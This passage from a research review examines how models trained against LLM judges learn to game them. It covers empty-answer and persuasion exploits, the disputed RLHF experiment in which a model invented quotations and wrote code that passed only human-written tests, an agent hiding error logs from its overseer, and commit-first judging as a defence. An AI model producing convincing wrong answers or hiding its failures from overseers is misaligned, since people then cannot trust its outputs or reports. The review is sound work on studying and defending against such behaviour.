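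Their remedy is to refine the rubric so that it better distinguishes among the best answers. GPT-4.1 compared pairs of excellent answers from strong models and added criteria that told them apart. On health questions, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with the refined rubrics beat a reference model 34% of the time, compared with 22% when GPT-4.1 had written the rubrics from the prompts alone. GPT-4.1 also judged those comparisons, so the result could partly reflect its own preferences. On HealthBench, which uses criteria from medical experts, the score rose from 0.30 to 0.35. Refining the rubric does seem to help, but one that separates excellent answers from good ones won't necessarily catch a false answer that reads like an excellent one.

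### Judges have many weaknesses to find

The selection argument would matter little in practice if capable judges had no serious biases. Researchers have tested judges for biases without training any models, by editing answers and seeing how the scores change.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave judges ten empty answers, such as a single colon or a stock opening phrase. The judges could see the correct answer. On questions from many subjects, Llama 3 70B accepted the empty answers 66% of the time on average, Qwen2.5 72B 51% and GPT-4o 10%. OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet accepted fewer than 1%, although o1 accepted one phrase on 11% of questions in another set. Neither asking judges to reason first nor taking a majority vote reliably prevented these errors.

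The researchers discovered the problem by accident, when a training run collapsed and the policy began writing little except such phrases. They then retrained two judges with 20,000 additional examples of empty openings marked as wrong. The new judges accepted almost none of the ten test answers, none of which were in the training data, and the smaller judge still agreed closely with human graders. So developers can repair a known weakness, and the repair covers similar tricks. But the researchers learned of this weakness only because a run failed, and an empty answer is much easier to recognize than a subtle mistake.

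Persuasive wording has a smaller effect. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, asked 14 judges to score deliberately flawed mathematics solutions from 0 to 5, with and without added persuasive appeals. The appeals raised scores by up to 8%, or about 0.3 points. GPT-4o was the most resistant, with increases of up to 4.2%, but larger judges were generally not much harder to sway. Appeals to consistency with the judge's past verdicts had the largest effect, while pleas for sympathy raised the score in only 7 of 24 comparisons. The flawed solutions often scored around 3.5 even without persuasion, which may be the more serious problem. Some of those marks, though, could be fair credit for sound steps.

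GRPO can magnify a score difference as small as 0.1 points. If seven wrong answers in a group score 3.5 and an eighth scores 3.6 because it flatters the judge, the eighth is reinforced as strongly as a lone correct answer would be. Random variation in the other scores would weaken this effect, but even a small, steady advantage can add up over thousands of prompts.

The judges in both studies are now several generations old, and the large differences between them in the colon test suggest that current models would do better on such crude tricks. The tests also do not show how often a policy would find these tricks during training.

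### Staying close to the starting model, or stopping early

Optimists can accept all of this and reply that developers don't have to optimize so hard. If accuracy rises before it falls, developers can limit how far the policy moves or stop training near the peak.

A limit on KL divergence works well when correct answers are more common than convincing wrong ones. In the first example, 10% of the policy's answers are correct and 2% are convincing but wrong. Giving only correct answers requires a KL divergence of log 10, or 2.3, from the starting policy, and giving only convincing wrong answers requires 3.9, so a limit between the two allows the first change and blocks the second. On the hard problem, only 0.1% of answers are correct, so giving only correct answers requires 6.9, while giving only convincing wrong ones still requires 3.9. Any limit loose enough to let the policy learn the correct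 answer therefore also lets it learn the convincing wrong one.

The limit therefore has to suit the judge and the task. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a rule for reward models trained on comparisons between answers. If *M* is the number of comparisons, *K* the limit on KL divergence, σ the spread of true quality, and *p* the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, then

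gain in true quality ≤ σ √(2 × min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)}).

The limit should grow only with the logarithm of the data. Setting it lower gives up possible gains, while setting it higher risks exploiting the reward model's errors. More data also has steeply diminishing returns. If *p* is 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by less than 40%. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, which treated a 70-billion-parameter reward model's scores as the truth, the predicted pattern explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

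The rule is less helpful for a prompted judge, which has no set of comparisons to count. The theory also assumes that comparing some answers reveals nothing about the quality of others. A judge that can follow an unfamiliar argument step by step may exceed this ceiling, but in that case the developer has no formula for how far to train the model.

Early stopping has a similar difficulty. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty on KL divergence had the same effect as stopping earlier and did not improve the true quality reached at a given distance from the starting model, though they caution that this may depend on the training settings. With either method, someone has to choose the distance, and the best choice depends on how common convincing mistakes are. In the best-of-n example, stopping at 17 samples is ideal if 2% of answers are convincing mistakes. If only 0.02% are, stopping there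 gives 83% accuracy, whereas 100 samples would give 98%. Choosing well requires an estimate of the true accuracy, from an answer key for at least some of the prompts or from experts who carefully check some of the answers.

Developers can also replace the judge during training. Gao and colleagues estimate that dividing a run into *k* stages, with a reward model trained on fresh human feedback at each stage, adds β*d* log *k* to the final quality. They assume, without testing, that α and β stay the same at every stage and that the distances add across stages. The improvement also requires new feedback that is accurate about the policy's latest answers. If the people or models giving that feedback find the same mistakes convincing, each new judge will learn to reward them again.

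Both sides can accept that judges have biases and that unlimited optimization would find them. They disagree about whether an ordinary training run goes far enough to find them, and about whether a better judge makes convincing mistakes too rare to matter or leaves the ones that are hardest to detect. They also disagree about how much protection remains when the judge is weaker than the model being trained, and about whether success in mathematics and code is good evidence about medicine, science or writing, where nobody has a full answer key. Optimists expect developers to notice falling accuracy in time to stop, but pessimists doubt it because the reward keeps rising.

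## Did human-feedback training teach models to mislead? A disputed experiment

The best-known evidence that ordinary training produces convincing wrong answers is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). Wen and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made a model's wrong answers more convincing to people while barely improving its accuracy. They had not told the model to deceive, and they wrote that the effect "naturally emerges from standard, innocuous practices". Kenton and colleagues still cited the result in August 2026 as showing that RLHF can reward convincing but flawed outputs. By then, other researchers had found serious faults in the experiment's code, and in the one setting they corrected, training made the model more accurate.

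### The experiment

Wen and colleagues trained two models with 7 billion parameters each. One, a Llama 2 model, answered questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test with passages of about 5,000 tokens. It had to choose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, then argue for its choice. The other, a DeepSeek-Coder model, wrote Python programs for problems from APPS, a benchmark with an average of 34 tests per problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

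The researchers used three substitutes for human verdicts during training. For the reading questions, they trained one reward model on human verdicts from Khan and colleagues' debate study and another on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts. For programming, they watched people check code and found that they wrote only two or three simple tests per program. The researchers therefore rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This rule's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's. The correlation between true correctness and human verdicts was only 0.49.

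The researchers then paid people to judge answers from before and after training, without telling them which were which. For the reading questions, 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. They earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program, could run their own tests, and earned up to $9 for a judgment that was both confident and correct.

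| Task and source of reward | Rise in human approval | Human error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, verdicts from the debate study | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading questions, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

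Correctness hardly changed in any of the three settings. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, about 100 in each setting, so differences in which problems it solved can't explain the rise. In the first setting, people ended up doing worse than if they had guessed. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors after the model was trained, so a few gullible people can't explain the rise either. Evaluators used the full three minutes on reading-comprehension questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they hadn't become lazier.

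Most people take around a quarter of an hour to read a passage of 5,000 tokens, so in three minutes the evaluators could do little more than look for the parts an argument mentioned. Even before the model was trained, they accepted more than 40% of the wrong answers to reading questions. The experiment is therefore about hurried evaluators, but such people also supply much of the feedback that developers use.

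For comparison, Wen and colleagues also trained the models on the answer key. Correctness rose, and the models' wrong answers misled people far less than after training on the substitute rewards. This suggests that the training algorithm worked and that the flawed rewards made the wrong answers more persuasive.

### How the wrong answers persuaded

Before training, the model often undermined its own wrong answers. It might start by defending option A and end by defending B, or quote something irrelevant. After training, it defended one answer throughout, and its reasoning errors became harder to spot. It also invented more convincing evidence. To support a wrong answer about funding for open-access journals, it made up a quotation with figures claiming that open access would add billions to the British and American economies. One evaluator agreed because the "statement and statistics indicate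 that the answer is correct".

The trained model's programs passed the tests that people tended to write. In one example, the program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test. The trained model's incorrect programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. These programs contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that people look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

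Wen and colleagues also tried a method that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, but it did no better than the evaluators. Although it had almost perfectly identified faulty code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it, it was hardly better than chance on the programs from this experiment. This could mean that persuasive errors leave no trace of deliberate deception, perhaps because the model isn't representing its answer as false.

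### Faults in the training setup

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) began as a plan to extend the experiment to AI feedback. Chandna and colleagues reran the reading-comprehension training with the Chatbot Arena reward model and, like Wen and colleagues, saw reward rise and accuracy fall slightly. But their trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already answered B 88.5% of the time.

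So they checked the code and found that the model being trained received only the first 482 tokens of each story, about a tenth of the average passage. They gave GPT-4o the full and shortened stories and asked whether the shortened ones still contained enough information to answer the question. Its answer was no for 88.6% of the training stories and 86.4% of the validation stories. GPT-4o answered more than 90% of the questions correctly when it had the full text, so its assessment is probably a reasonable guide.

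Shortening the stories limited how accurate a model could be. A model that correctly answered every question the shortened text settles and guessed the rest would be right about 57% of the time on the validation stories, barely above chance. A model may guess better than chance on some questions, but accuracy still had little room to rise. That makes it much less surprising that approval rose but correctness did not.

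The reward models had even less information. They received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but none of the story, so they couldn't check the argument they were scoring. An invented quotation could therefore score as high as a real one, which probably helps explain the fabricated evidence. Chandna and colleagues complain that the paper never mentions these limits. An appendix table does list the reward models' inputs, and the story isn't among them, but the main text doesn't discuss the omission, and few readers would have guessed it from a description of standard training.

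The programming setup had milder faults. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, so the model sometimes didn't see the whole task. It also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that evaluators found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the programming result.

### The corrected run

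Chandna and colleagues then repaired the reading-comprehension setting that used the Chatbot Arena reward model. They gave both the policy and the reward model the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the model reason before choosing an answer. Reward and true accuracy now rose together, with accuracy going from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

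To isolate the effect of the missing text, they repeated the run with the new model and prompts but restored the original limits on the story text. Accuracy stayed close to chance. The difference between this run and the fully corrected one is good evidence that access to the story made most of the improvement possible.

It is weaker evidence about what caused the original failure. Chandna and colleagues attribute the reward hacking "entirely" to the missing information, but by their own definition the hacking had already disappeared in the run that kept the story limits, so the new model or the new prompts must have played some part. Their definition requires accuracy to fall as reward rises. A model already guessing between two options has little accuracy to lose, so it could become more persuasive without meeting the definition.

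The corrected prompts may also have made cheating harder. They included a notice to the policy and the reward model that a checker would mark which quotations matched the story word for word, as in Khan and colleagues' debates. This is a sensible precaution, but it goes beyond letting the judge read the text. Some of the gain may also have come from the policy learning to finish its answers, since many responses early in training ran out of space before reaching a conclusion.

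The most important omission is that Chandna and colleagues didn't show their corrected model's answers to people, so they can't say whether its remaining mistakes became more convincing. At 72% accuracy, the model still gets 28 of every 100 answers wrong, and training could have made wrong answers more persuasive as well as rarer. Wen and colleagues mainly measured the share of wrong answers that people accept, and nobody has repeated that measurement with the faults corrected.

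They also didn't test the other reading-comprehension reward, but they expect the same problem there because its reward model wasn't given the stories either. On programming, they only checked the starting model's accuracy and measured how often the code cut off problems and sample solutions. They didn't do more partly because each corrected reading-comprehension run needed eight high-end processors for about three days.

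Their criticism is narrower than their paper's title might suggest. They accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say this has already happened in deployed systems trained on users' ratings. They also consider the risk plausible for future models and training methods. But they object that this experiment provides little evidence about how often standard training with hired raters leads models to mislead people, and that its faults probably inflated the effect considerably.

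### The reply from the original researchers

The first version of the critique, posted in December 2025, includes a response from the original team. Wen and colleagues say the reward models' flaws were part of the design, because they wanted to imitate flawed human supervision. They argue that people with limited time can't check a long article against every answer, so a reward model without the article is a reasonable stand-in for them. They also say popular training software often shortens long inputs, and many companies can't afford to train on full documents even if the largest developers can. They still consider the deception unintended, because they never prompted the model to deceive or directly rewarded it for deceiving people.

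The argument about limited time has some merit. A rater who skims a few paragraphs resembles a judge that has seen little of the story, and the evaluators in the experiment missed many errors even with the whole passage available. But a rater who skims can still look up a suspicious quotation, which these reward models could not do. The judges in Khan and colleagues' study also lacked the story, but they had verified quotations and, in the debates, an opponent to point out problems.

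The defense of shortened inputs is less persuasive. Shortening may be common, but a developer who wanted correct answers would try not to remove the information needed to answer almost nine in ten questions. Shortening also does little to simulate a hurried rater, because it limits what the model being trained can know as well as what the judge can check.

The reply also calls the experiment a "model organism", a system that researchers deliberately give a problem in order to study it. Such experiments can show how misleading behavior arises and whether a proposed remedy works. But an experiment with deliberately flawed supervision can't show that the behavior emerges from standard practice, which was the paper's most striking claim.

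### What a judge can see

Both sides' results fit a more limited conclusion, that a judge without access to the relevant facts rewards persuasion. The original reward models couldn't tell a real quotation from an invented one, so training made the invented ones more convincing. When the judge and the policy could both read the story, telling the truth became a better way to earn reward. Khan and colleagues' results without training also support this conclusion, since their model judges did far better when they could read the story. A judge's access to evidence can therefore matter as much as its ability. Even a more capable reward model in the original experiment would have had nothing to check the quotations against.

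*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), a theoretical study of the same problem, considers an AI agent that installs software while a person sees only a log of its output. The agent can add a command that hides error messages. If the person is too trusting, a log without errors looks like success, and training rewards the agent for hiding its failures. An agent that has done the job properly may also produce a long, unwanted log to prove it, because the person would otherwise underestimate its work. Both problems come from the person's limited view and can occur even when the person reasons well about what is visible.

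*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists evaluators' limited view as a tractable problem and people's tendency to be misled as a fundamental one. Wen and colleagues presented their result as evidence of the fundamental problem. The critique shows that much of the reading-comprehension result may instead come from the judges' limited view, which a developer can address by giving them the document. That is easy for a 5,000-token story but harder when the evidence is spread over millions of tokens of an agent's work, or when nobody has collected it yet.

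The programming result holds up better. Its reward came from running the programs, so it was accurate for the two tests it used, and shortened problem descriptions explain less of what happened. The result still fits the point about access, because the reward covered only two of about 34 tests. The result is evidence that training on a few predictable checks produces programs that pass the checks people think of, which is somewhat different from persuading a judge with an argument.

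*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides evidence, independent of this code, that approval and misleading language can rise together. In that study, RLHF increased the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. On a benchmark of marketplace conversations, it also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that are literally true but misleading. These measure style and candor, though, and a vaguely worded answer can still be correct.

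Fluri, one of the critics, also helped supervise a broader paper about experiments of this kind, *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026). Gupta and colleagues observe that researchers often report a single configuration without testing whether their design choices affect the result. When Gupta's team rescored identical model outputs with different judges and cutoffs, the measured rate of misalignment ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. The corrected run also covers only one reward model and one reading test, so the same caution applies to it.

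The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about ordinary training than people who cite it suggest. It is good evidence that people under time pressure accept more wrong answers from a model trained to satisfy a judge that can't check its claims, but weak evidence that the same happens when the judge has the relevant documents and the model has enough information to be right. Researchers could settle this with a fairly simple experiment in which they train a model with full access to the stories, then measure how many of the remaining wrong answers people accept.

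## Mathematics and code: what judges accept when answers can be checked

School mathematics avoids the main fault of the reading-comprehension experiment, because a short word problem contains everything the model and the judge need. These problems also come with answer keys, so grading them doesn't require a judge. Researchers still train models against judges on them, because they can hide the key from both and use it to measure how far the judge's verdicts drift from the correct answers.

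Judges are much less accurate when they can't see the correct answer. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) includes a test on 500 pairs from GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school math word problems. Balanced accuracy was 0.645 for a judge with no help and 0.919 for a judge that could see the correct answer, partly because the second judge only had to check whether a solution's final number matched that answer. Results from judges that can see the answer are therefore a poor guide to how judges will perform on tasks with no answer key.

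### Higher acceptance without higher accuracy

In Zhou's main experiment, Qwen3 4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, wrote four answers to each GSM8K training problem and then judged them itself without the answer key. Zhou trained the model to prefer an answer it had accepted over one it had rejected. After two rounds of this, Zhou tested it on 1,319 new problems.

| | Before training | After training |
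|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge accepts | 72% | 94% |
| Answers that are correct | 21% | 20% |
| Judge–truth gap | 51 points | 74 points |
| Wrong answers the judge accepts | 65% | 91% |

The first three rows are averages of three runs, and the last row comes from one of those runs. The model hadn't learned an obvious trick. The wrong answers that the judge accepted after training were shorter on average than those it accepted before, and they were tidy but contained faulty arithmetic.

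To check whether the judge caused the inflation, Zhou repeated the training using the answer key instead of the judge to assign rewards. The gap changed by less than one point, and accuracy rose by three points.

The three-point change in accuracy is small, probably because of the experiment's unusual answer format more than the judge. Zhou had switched off the model's reasoning and told it to return only a final answer and a trace in a fixed format. The same model gets 93% of these problems right when it can work them out. Zhou suppressed the reasoning to leave plenty of wrong answers for the judge to accept, but this also left little that the model could learn from any reward. The main finding is therefore the rise in acceptance, not the flat accuracy.

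The judge was also poor before training, when only about 28% of the answers it accepted were correct. Its *J*, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, was still positive at 0.31. Under the simplified model of Rad and colleagues, any positive *J* should make wrong answers disappear. But *J* fell to 0.06 as the mistakes became more convincing, a change their model doesn't account for.

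### How large the gap can grow

The judge–truth gap can't exceed the policy's error rate, and Zhou compared this ceiling with the measured gap in several settings.

| Task and form of answer | Accuracy before training | Ceiling on the gap | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, reasoning suppressed, 4B model | 21% | 79 points | 74 points |
| School mathematics, reasoning suppressed, 8B model | 32% | 68 points | 62 points |
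| School mathematics, normal reasoning, 4B model | 84% | 16 points | 9 points |
| TruthfulQA, 4B model | 89% | 11 points | −4 points |

The bound is close to plain arithmetic and could fail only if accuracy dropped during training, though Zhou calls it falsifiable. The experiment adds the finding that training brought the gap to within about six points of the ceiling when the policy was usually wrong.

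The nine-point gap with normal reasoning is reassuring about the average quality of the model's answers, but it was small mainly because there were few mistakes for the judge to accept. The judge in that run still accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training, so it can't be relied on to catch the mistakes that remain.

The ceiling depends on how often this particular policy fails, which can differ from how hard the problems look. On the harder levels of a competition mathematics test, the 4B model with reasoning on got 64% right, and the gap before any training was again about nine points.

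Room for error doesn't guarantee a large gap between acceptance and accuracy either. When Llama 3.1 8B judged its own answers, it accepted only 13% of the wrong ones at the start, and its acceptance and accuracy diverged less. Zhou also ran the experiment five times with Google's Gemma 3 12B as both policy and judge, at an accuracy of about 24%. Acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points in three runs while accuracy stayed the same, and it didn't rise in the other two. The runs differed only in their random seeds, so a developer who tries a judge once and sees no inflation may have been lucky.

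### The same test with written reasoning

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, let the policies write out their working, which removes the strangest feature of Zhou's main experiment. Wang trained two even smaller Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K with GRPO, pairing them with eight judges in 12 combinations. These are the results for four of the pairings, all with Qwen2.5 judges, after 150 steps:

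| Policy | Judge | Judge acceptance | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| 0.5B | 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| 1.5B | 1.5B | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| 1.5B | 7B | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |

Acceptance rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it. In none of the 12 did average accuracy gain more than four points at any stage. When the answer key supplied the reward instead, the 1.5B policy gained about five points, so the judge reward had cost it something it could have learned. The 0.5B policy made no clear gain even with the key, and for that model the flat accuracy says nothing against the judge. (Wang's main question, whether the judge's own ability or its lead over the policy sets the pace, remained open.)

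One of the accepted mistakes was an ordinary addition error. In the problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The 1.5B policy correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, but added them up to 31 instead of 41. The 7B judge gave this solution a score of 0.82.

A judge could catch that error by redoing the sum, but Wang's judges had no chance to do so. They had to reply immediately, and the reward came from the probability of "Yes" against "No" as that reply. Developers can now use judges that reason before they answer, so the experiment is better evidence about quick verdicts than about judges in general. There is less doubt about the grading. Wang checked 300 answers that the judges had accepted and the grading program had marked wrong, and the program had misread only 5.7% of them.

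### Why several judges make the same mistake

Zhou's trained policy seems to have learned more than the quirks of one judge, because it also became more convincing to the Llama and Gemma judges, as described earlier, and to larger Qwen judges. Qwen3 8B accepted 59% of the policy's wrong answers before training and 83% afterwards, and Qwen3 14B accepted 57% before and 77% afterwards.

Requiring the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges to agree hardly helped. The panel passed 55% of the wrong answers, while its strictest member alone passed 57%. The 55% comes from the most favorable of three runs, and the average was 65%.

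A panel of judges can help less than expected when the same wrong answers fool all of them. In an invented example, suppose half of a model's wrong answers look plausible, and each of three judges accepts 90% of the plausible ones and 10% of the rest. Each judge then accepts half of all wrong answers. If their errors were unrelated, all three would accept only one in eight wrong answers. But because they all respond to plausibility, they unanimously accept 73% of the plausible wrong answers, which is more than a third of all wrong answers. If training then makes every wrong answer plausible, the panel accepts 73% of them.

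Changing the voting rule doesn't help. Zhou proves that making wrong answers more plausible can't lower the panel's false-positive rate, as long as every judge is more likely to accept a more plausible answer and an extra vote in favor never counts against an answer. The proof covers only judges that respond to plausibility in this way, and a judge that solves the problem itself has a reason to reject a plausible mistake.

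Shared errors explain only part of Zhou's result. If the three judges had erred independently, the panel would still have passed 47% of the wrong answers, because two of the judges accepted more than 90% on their own. Mostly, the panel failed because the policy's mistakes had become convincing to each judge separately. Using the panel as the training reward raised the share of the policy's wrong answers it accepted from 41% to 73%, and the share accepted by a larger judge outside the panel from 56% to 85%.

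Better judges don't obviously have more independent errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often judges choose the wrong answer on the same examples. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their votes carry about as much independent information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

separate judges. For ten small open-weight judges, ρ was 0.21, which makes the ten worth about 3.5. Three frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were much more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their correlation was 0.56. All three made the same error together 7.7 times as often as chance would predict, and a majority vote among them was right 93% of the time, hardly better than one of them alone. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had already found that more accurate models share more of their errors.

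Hossain and colleagues got more independent votes by mixing frontier judges with small ones, but the mixed panel's majority was right slightly less often than the three frontier models' majority. A shared error is also hard to detect from a panel's scores alone. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains that such an error shifts the average score without causing any disagreement.

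Different judges also reject the same correct answers. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or reply "I don't know". The 750 training questions included 12 about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that a Llama model answered correctly. A strict judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, the model was tested on new questions about former capitals that it had answered correctly before training, and it replied "I don't know" to 98% of them. It still named present-day capitals. Training with a majority vote of five judges did nearly as much damage, because the judges rejected the same correct answers.

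The wrong answers that judges accepted were different, because the policy memorized each one for its own question and only about 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. This supports the optimists, at least for short facts, which leave a policy no room to argue. The policy can't reuse a wrong capital city on the next question, but it can reuse a persuasive way of setting out a calculation on many problems.

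### Choosing the judge's favorite program

Zhou found a similar divergence in programming without any training and with the policy's reasoning left on. Qwen3 1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and then judged them. Hidden tests measured whether they worked. The judge–truth gap was 0.20 for a single program per problem and 0.59 when Zhou kept the judge's favorite of the 16. The judge approved of nearly nine in ten of these favorites, but only 29% passed the tests, compared with 27% of the single programs.

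Selection helped surprisingly little, given that this judge accepted working programs about twice as often as faulty ones. The judge was probably mostly distinguishing easy problems from hard ones. If the model's 16 programs for each problem nearly all work or nearly all fail, a judge can do well across problems and still be no use for choosing among answers to the same problem. GRPO also compares only answers to the same problem, so a judge's overall accuracy could overstate its usefulness for GRPO training too.

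A larger judge from the same family narrowed the gap at 16 samples to 0.38. A panel also helped more than in the mathematics experiment. When three judges all had to agree, they passed 16% of the faulty programs, compared with 26% for the strictest of the three alone, although nobody had optimized the programs to satisfy the judges. The wording of the prompt mattered at least as much as the choice of judge. On the same programs, Llama 3.1 8B had a gap of −0.11 under strict instructions, when it rejected almost everything, and 0.72 under lenient ones.

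### Commit-first judging

Zhou tried to make the judge check answers more carefully by prompting it to solve each problem itself and reject the answer when uncertain. The judge still accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers.

In commit-first judging, the judge must write its own final answer in a fixed form before comparing it with the policy's answer. It accepts the policy's answer if the two match and rejects it if they don't. On the problem about the pictures, a judge following these steps would write 41, find 31 at the end of the solution and reject it, however sensible the working looked.

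The same judge's false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, although it could still see the policy's answer. Hiding the answer until the judge had finished worked equally well, and the judge still accepted 97% of correct answers.

The method works because a wrong answer can now pass only if the judge independently makes the same mistake. The judge's false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those problems, which Zhou puts at 7%. This also explains why the careful-checking prompt failed. The judge accepted 72% of wrong answers under that prompt, so it can't have been solving the problems independently and must have drawn on the solution it was shown.

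Extra reasoning may explain some of the improvement. Zhou's ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens, while the judge that solved problems unaided in the Gemma experiments could write 2,048 and had its reasoning switched on. A fair test would give both judges the same token limit and reasoning setting.

Zhou's small test used the version that hides the policy's answer as a training reward. This prevented the inflation, and the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs. But accuracy stayed flat, so the test shows that this reward is hard to game, not that a model learns anything from it.

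The larger limitation is that the judge must be able to solve the problem, in effect writing the missing answer key. A judge that gets the problem wrong will reject correct answers that differ from its own. In Zhou's programming test with 16 samples, having the judge commit to its own solution first reduced the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for the 8B judge but raised it from 0.59 to 0.64 for the 1.7B judge, because most of the smaller model's solutions were wrong.

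The judge also needs an answer to match against the policy's, such as a number or a program, and an essay has no equivalent. Unlike two correct numbers, two correct programs can look quite different, so in the programming test the judge committed to a sketch of an algorithm or a complete program and then had to decide whether the policy's program agreed with it.

Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, tested the method with much stronger models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 96 programs per run in rounds of eight, starting each new round from the two best programs of the previous one. Half of each program's score came from tests used during the search and half from a Claude Opus 4.8 judge. One task was to merge intervals that overlap or touch. In two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 programs scored well but failed hidden tests, because they also merged intervals such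 as 1–2 and 3–4, which don't touch. The judge had found the line of code that caused this error and cited it as a reason for full marks.

Commit-first judging reduced those counts to zero. But on a second task, reading durations from text, it raised the counts from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. The judge's own program accepted badly formed durations, so the judge rewarded other programs that did the same.

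Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model than Opus, was the safer ordinary judge on the interval task. With Haiku judging, only 4 of the 96 programs in a run scored well but failed the hidden tests. Haiku also solved the task itself in all three attempts, while Opus solved it in only one of three, so commit-first judging with Opus may have worked on this task partly by luck. Gozel recommends having a judge attempt the tasks before relying on it, which costs pennies but requires hidden tests for at least some of them.

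Zhou's study is small. It used four short tasks, two of which showed no problem under either method, and Zhou is founding a company that assesses automated judges. The study's survey of existing software is easier to verify. Of 24 default judge set-ups in eight popular evaluation frameworks, none used commit-first judging. Nine told the judge to work the problem out with the answer in view, which is the approach that failed in Zhou's test. All nine inherited that instruction from the same prompt, including its typing error.

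### Proofs that a program can check

Written proofs are hard to judge because a problem may have many valid proofs and there is no final number to match. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) tested 20 frontier models as graders and found that they still fell short of agreement with experts. In *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026), a model revised its proofs in response to a grader's objections, and in some cases the grader ended up accepting deeply flawed proofs almost every time. Repeated checks can help when a grader notices a flaw only occasionally. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) accepts a proof only if it passes every one of eight separate checks, and its system graded proofs better than GPT-5.5.

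For a growing part of mathematics and software, developers can now do without the judge. In a language such as Lean, the policy writes its proof as code, and a program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules, so persuasive wording has no effect. Until recently, writing such proofs took too much work for most purposes, but AI models now do much of it. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which took 24 days to produce a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a result whose original proof runs to about 15,000 pages.

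The work also exposed a convincing mistake by human mathematicians. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that a published proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, one of the results on which the classification depends, contains a fault. The theorem is true, as Cook (2026) notes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, so a judge that checked only the conclusion would have had no reason to reject the faulty proof.

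Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover only particular test programs, inputs under 64 megabytes and a simplified model of the computer. They rule out crashes and memory errors, but a program without either can still compute the wrong result.

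Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, point out in *The proof is in the spec* that a checked proof establishes only what its specification states about the system as modeled. A policy rewarded for proofs that pass could therefore do well by proving something easier than the developer meant. Somebody still has to decide whether the formal statement matches the intention. If another language model does this, the result again depends on a judge, although that judge has less to read. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, and nobody who trusts the proof checker's kernel has to follow the proof. But the specification of a large program can run to many pages and could easily contain a convincing mistake.

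## What happens when the judge is weaker than the model

A judge that can solve a problem can check the policy's answer against its own, but developers don't always have such a judge. They may have to grade a new model with an older or cheaper one, or with people. A judge that starts out as capable as the policy also falls behind as the policy learns.

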